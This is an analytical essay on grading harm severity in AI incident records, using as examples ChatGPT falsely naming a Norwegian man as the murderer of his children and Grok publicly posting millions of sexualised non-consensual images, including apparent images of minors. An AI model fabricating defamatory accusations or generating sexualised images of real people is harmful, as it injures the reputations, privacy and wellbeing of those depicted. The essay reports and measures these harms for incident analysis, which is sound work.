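Letting people contest grades can also introduce bias, because people with time, confidence and good English will probably do it more often. If most successful challenges raise the grade, incidents whose victims never complain will end up with lower grades for the same harm. The editor can estimate this effect by regrading a random sample of uncontested incidents. If many of those grades also rise, the original grading was too low, and the editor should correct it for all incidents.

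## Two incidents graded step by step, with one victim and with many

In March 2025 a Norwegian man complained that ChatGPT had accused him of murdering his children, in text that perhaps nobody else had read. Around New Year 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok publicly posted millions of sexualised images, many of real people who had not consented. The grades below are illustrative. They apply the untested five-level scale to public documents, and another careful grader could reach different ones.

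### An accusation with one known reader

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen with three sons. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and had received a 21-year prison sentence in a case that shocked Norway. But the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of his sons, and the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one. The full text is in noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the data protection group filed for him with the Norwegian regulator.

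| Component | Grade | Confidence | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1 | Low | Unknown |
| Treatment | 3 | Medium | 4 |
| Distress | 3 | Low | 2 |

The answer accused Holmen, by his full name, of killing his children, and few accusations are graver. His standing still gets a 1, because the only known reader was Holmen himself. noyb's lawyers had good reason to mention any friend or employer who had turned against him, but they wrote only that the answer could harm his private life if it spread in his community. The press coverage that followed probably reached far more people than the answer did, but it presented the accusation as false, as the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* does in its opening sentence.

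Holmen's loss of standing gets a 1 because another reader would have had to ask ChatGPT about a man with no public profile, and there is no sign that anyone did. The best argument for "unknown" instead is that only OpenAI's logs could show whether anyone else received the story. "Unknown" would be the right entry if the answer had appeared on a public page. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), Holmen says that what scares him most is that someone could read the answer and believe it. The grade has low confidence because anyone who did ask may have had an important reason, such as a job application.

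The entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), describes the answer as "directly causing reputational harm". The OECD seems to infer the harm from the gravity of the words alone. An evaluator who found the same answer while testing a model could reasonably give it a 5 for standing, because the evaluator assumes twenty readers with no reason to doubt it. But recording that 5 as Holmen's actual loss would be wrong, because people who know the family can see that the boys are alive and that their father isn't in prison.

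Holmen's treatment gets a 3 because level 3 includes false accusations of shameful crimes. Confidence is only medium because the public copy of noyb's complaint hides the link to the stored conversation, although noyb gave the regulator that link and quotes the whole answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* also notes that how the answer came about is unclear.

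A grader could argue for a 4, because killing one's own children is far more shameful than stealing from an employer, yet both accusations fall at level 3. This is a good reason to rewrite the scale. Until the team does, the grader should follow the written level, because a private exception would make Holmen's grade impossible to compare with other people's.

The evidence for distress is weaker. noyb writes that the answer "deeply troubled" Holmen. It says he still felt distress and fear after OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT and the chatbot stopped repeating the story, because he could not be sure that the false data was gone. This suggests that the distress lasted longer than a few days. But neither document mentions lost sleep or people he avoided, which are the signs of level 3, and noyb was arguing on his behalf. A grader could reasonably require those signs before going above level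 2.

No regulator has decided the complaint. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. It also argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over ChatGPT. But the Irish regulator had taken the lead by 30 June 2025, and in late November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending.

A ruling against OpenAI would not change the three grades, but another of noyb's requests might. noyb wants OpenAI to notify everyone who received the answer, which would require OpenAI to find out whether anyone besides Holmen did.

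### How many images Grok posted

From 24 December 2025, any user of the social network X could reply to someone's photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok's account would post the altered image publicly. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. On 8 January X restricted the feature to paying users. About a week later, it said it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing.

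Three groups of researchers estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| Source of estimate | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

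The *Times* used two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images. With the help of AI, it judged 12,995 of them sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated that there were more than 23,000 such images in total.

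The estimates agree fairly well. The *Times* figure averages about 8,300 images an hour over its period, and the Center's averages about 11,400. Oh's hourly figure, from Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), is a little lower. Sampling error is small for the 3 million total but not for the images of children. Even if the group classified every image correctly, the 101 images of children in its sample are compatible with a true total of about 19,000 to 28,000.

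The definitions matter more than sampling error. The Center counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in underwear or swimwear, so its total could include a picture a man requested of himself in swimming trunks. Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess consent. Yet the OECD monitor's entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

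Most of the 3 million images were probably non-consensual. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* describes a sample of about 500 posts that a doctoral researcher in Dublin collected. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. But the sample is small, and an editor can't use it to determine what share of the 3 million to count.

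None of these figures is the number of victims, because one person can appear in many images. Suppose three-quarters of the 3 million images showed someone without their consent. There would be about 1.1 million victims if each appeared in two of those images, and 375,000 if each appeared in six. X could narrow this range by counting the accounts whose photographs Grok altered.

### What regulators and courts have established

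Regulators have so far made few findings about the images. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. As of mid-October, it had not decided whether X broke its duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, which X then fixed, but that finding wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok.

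The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Both facts belong in the field for blame.

The lawsuits are at an early stage. A South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action in California on 23 January 2026, and three other people have since joined her. The judge refused xAI's request to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A separate class action concerns abuse images of children that people allegedly made with Grok. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says two of the victims joined after someone used their family photographs. On 23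 November Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over the sexual deepfakes, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX is the defendant because it now owns X and xAI.

These rulings and filings have settled procedural questions only, so a grader has to treat the plaintiffs' accounts as allegations.

### Grading one woman

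The woman who started the California class action is a reasonable choice for a typical victim. On 2 January she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and the next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). Computer Weekly reports that in an AI Forensics study of posts from late December, 53% of images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed women. Her decision to sue makes her less typical, since people who sue may have suffered more than those who don't.

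| Component | Grade | Confidence | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Unknown | Not applicable | 1 |
| Treatment | 4 | Medium | 5 |
| Distress | 3 | Low | 2 |

Her treatment is a 4 because Grok posted a sexualised image of her, without nudity, where others could see it. She had chosen to appear clothed, and a stranger had Grok undress her in public. Some people would still grade it lower because many women post bikini pictures of themselves. The evidence is her own account, but it matches what the *Times* found Grok doing to many other women that week, so confidence is medium rather than low.

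The argument for a 5 is stronger. Nobody can be sure of removing every copy, and the purpose of such an edit is to expose someone who has not agreed to it. A grader could reasonably think that this matters more than how much clothing remains in the picture. But the written scale reserves level 5 for nude or sexual images of adults, and grading every bikini edit as a 5 would leave no room to grade the worse images higher. According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), those included women in transparent bikinis and women bent over with their genitals visible.

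Her standing is unknown, whereas Holmen's was a 1, because her image was public and nobody seems to have asked the people who saw it whether they thought less of her. According to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the image stayed up for three days, and she feared that her employer or co-workers would see it. That fear counts towards her distress. Her standing could be a 1 because people who found the image under her post could also see the request and Grok's reply, so they knew it was fake and may have thought less of the stranger who asked for it. But a copy can circulate without the request, and ridicule can make people respect someone less even when they know a picture is fake.

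She alleges severe emotional upset, disgust at what the stranger might be doing with the picture, and missed work. This fits level 3 for distress better than level 4, because she missed work while trying to get the post removed, not because she was unable to do her job for months. Level 2 is also possible, since most of the known evidence covers only a few days. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the judge let the plaintiffs stay anonymous and found their fear of retaliation reasonable. That slightly supports a longer period of distress, but the ruling concerned what might happen if they were named, not how the images had affected them.

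KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes the other three plaintiffs. Grok allegedly posted at least six altered images of a woman in Ohio over two days, and two of a man in New Jersey who had posted a shirtless photograph. The last plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to make it look as though he had just had sex with her when she was a minor. Her treatment would be a 5 even though nobody shared the images on X. The estimates above exclude her because they cover only what Grok's account posted publicly.

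Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises a complaint from Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of a website for Muslim women. She alleges that Grok put her in lingerie, removed her hijab and produced images with a racial slur written on her forehead. The treatment she describes is at least a 4, and a grader could defend a 5 by giving weight to what removing a hijab means to the person wearing it. She also says that after she reported the images, X hid them from her while everyone else could still see them, and that some were still public on 20 March. A grader should therefore not rely on what a victim can see on X to decide when an image came down.

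### Why the levels cannot be added

A single grade for the whole Grok incident would have to combine the severity levels of hundreds of thousands of people or more. We can't add these levels up because the scale is ordinal, so any numbers that keep the levels in order represent it equally well. Suppose one incident has 1,000 victims at level 2 and another has a single victim at level 5. Which incident has the higher total depends on the numbers chosen for the levels.

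| Numbers used for levels 1 to 5 | 1,000 people at level 2 | One person at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0, 1, 20, 400, 8,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

The incident with a thousand victims looks 400 times as bad as the incident with one victim in the top row, equally bad in the middle row and one-eighth as bad in the bottom row, although the grades are the same in every row. Which incident looks worse depends on whether level 5 is more or less than 1,000 times as bad as level 2, a question the graders never answered. Some people would deny that any number of brief upsets could outweigh one ruined life, and no set of finite numbers would express that view.

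An editor can still rank some pairs of incidents without choosing any numbers. For example, the editor could compare fake images at a school with fake images at a workplace by counting the people at or above each level.

| Number of people at | School | Workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or above | 83 | 73 |
| Level 3 or above | 33 | 33 |
| Level 4 or above | 13 | 9 |
| Level 5 | 3 | 1 |

Let N₂ be the number of people at level 2 or above, and so on, and let w₂ to w₅ be the numbers we choose for the levels, with level 1 counting as zero. The total is then:

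Total = w₂N₂ + (w₃ − w₂)N₃ + (w₄ − w₃)N₄ + (w₅ − w₄)N₅

Every bracket is positive as long as higher levels get higher numbers. The school has at least as many people as the workplace in every row, and more in three of them, so its total is higher for any such numbers, even though the workplace has more people at exactly level 3 (24 against 20). We can't use the test to rank the incident with 1,000 people at level 2 against the one with a single person at level 5, because each is ahead in a different row.

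### Three ways to report many victims

An editor can publish the worst level anyone suffered, the number of people at each level, or a combined index. *AI Harmonics*, the framework by Vei, Giudici and colleagues, uses an index to compare how concentrated severity ratings are in different categories of harm across many incidents. Applying the idea to the victims of one incident is an adaptation.

A simple index of this kind, which is not the framework's own formula, averages the shares of victims at or above each level from 2 to 5:

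Index = (S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅) / 4

It is 0 if everyone is at level 1, and 1 if everyone is at level 5. Here are the results the three methods would give for three invented incidents.

| Victims at each level | Worst level | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at level 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 at level 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 990 at level 2 and 10 at level 5 | 5 | 0.26 |

The worst level any victim reached is quick to read, and reporting it keeps many mild cases from obscuring a grave one. But it doesn't show whether one person or ten reached that level, and a single poorly documented case can determine it. Larger incidents also tend to score higher because, with more victims, there is a greater chance that one suffered unusually badly.

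The index can fall when an incident harms more people. Ten people at level 5 would score 1.00, but adding 990 people with milder harm cuts the score to 0.26, although nobody is better off. Because the index is based on shares, it also gives the same score to ten victims and ten million if they are spread over the levels in the same way. It depends on equal steps between levels, though it appears to use only their order, because it equals the average level minus 1, divided by 4. A measure of concentration avoids some of these faults but can rank a category highly because nearly all its incidents have the same low grade, as happened with environmental harm in the MIT data.

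Publishing the number of people at each level hides the least, so it should be the main report, with the worst level beside it. However, it does not produce a ranked list, and readers can misread the separate counts for standing, treatment and distress. If 100 people have a 4 for treatment and 100 have a 4 for distress, these could be the same 100 people or 200 different ones. The editor should say which, if the record shows it.

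For the Grok incident, most of those counts would be missing.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Worst level | 5 for treatment |
| Sexualised images that Grok posted publicly | About 3 million, including at least 1.8 million of women |
| People depicted without consent | Unknown |
| Treatment at level 5 | About 23,000 images that probably show children, plus an unknown number of adults |
| Treatment at level 4 | Unknown, but probably most of the adults depicted without consent |
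| Standing | Unknown for nearly everyone |
| Distress | Unknown for nearly everyone; a few people allege level 3 or higher |
| Images people made privately in the Grok app | Unknown |

The entry for children needs a note because the Center's definition included swimwear, so some of the images may be milder than the label suggests. An editor could improve the treatment counts by grading a random sample of the adult images. Measuring distress and standing would require a survey of victims, because the images alone can't show how they affected the people in them.

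### A 4 for humiliation and a 4 for injury

Many databases also record physical injuries, but a 4 for humiliation is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for injury. Suppose the injury scale has a broken arm at level 3, the loss of an eye at level 4 and death at level 5. The South Carolina woman's treatment is also a 4, but few people would say that a bikini image visible for three days was as bad as losing an eye. Both are 4s because each scale ranks cases of one kind against each other and happens to have five levels. Splitting the injury scale's level 3 in two would make the lost eye a 5 without the injury being any worse.

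The comparison can also go the other way. If level 4 on an injury scale meant any hospital stay, someone who spent two nights there with a broken leg might be far better off than someone who couldn't work for months after a sexual deepfake. So a database can't correct the mismatch by always lowering humiliation ratings by one level.

If a user of the database asks which of the two incidents was worse, the editor can give both grades with their descriptions. For example, the editor could say that the woman's treatment was in the second-highest of five levels for degrading conduct, and that the other person lost the sight of one eye. The editor can also rank extreme pairs, because nearly everyone agrees that a death is worse than a day's annoyance. Sorting all incidents by level would be misleading, because the same level number doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of suffering for different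 kinds of harm.

Some people have to choose between two such cases, such as a safety team that can fix only one of two faults this month. They can show a group of people descriptions of both cases, without the grades, and ask which is worse. If 130 of 200 people chose the lost eye, the database could report that 65% judged it worse, along with who they were, when they answered and whether victims of sexual fakes answered differently. That would be evidence about this pair of cases only. It wouldn't establish a general way to weigh humiliation against injury, so a different pair of cases graded 4 would need its own comparison.
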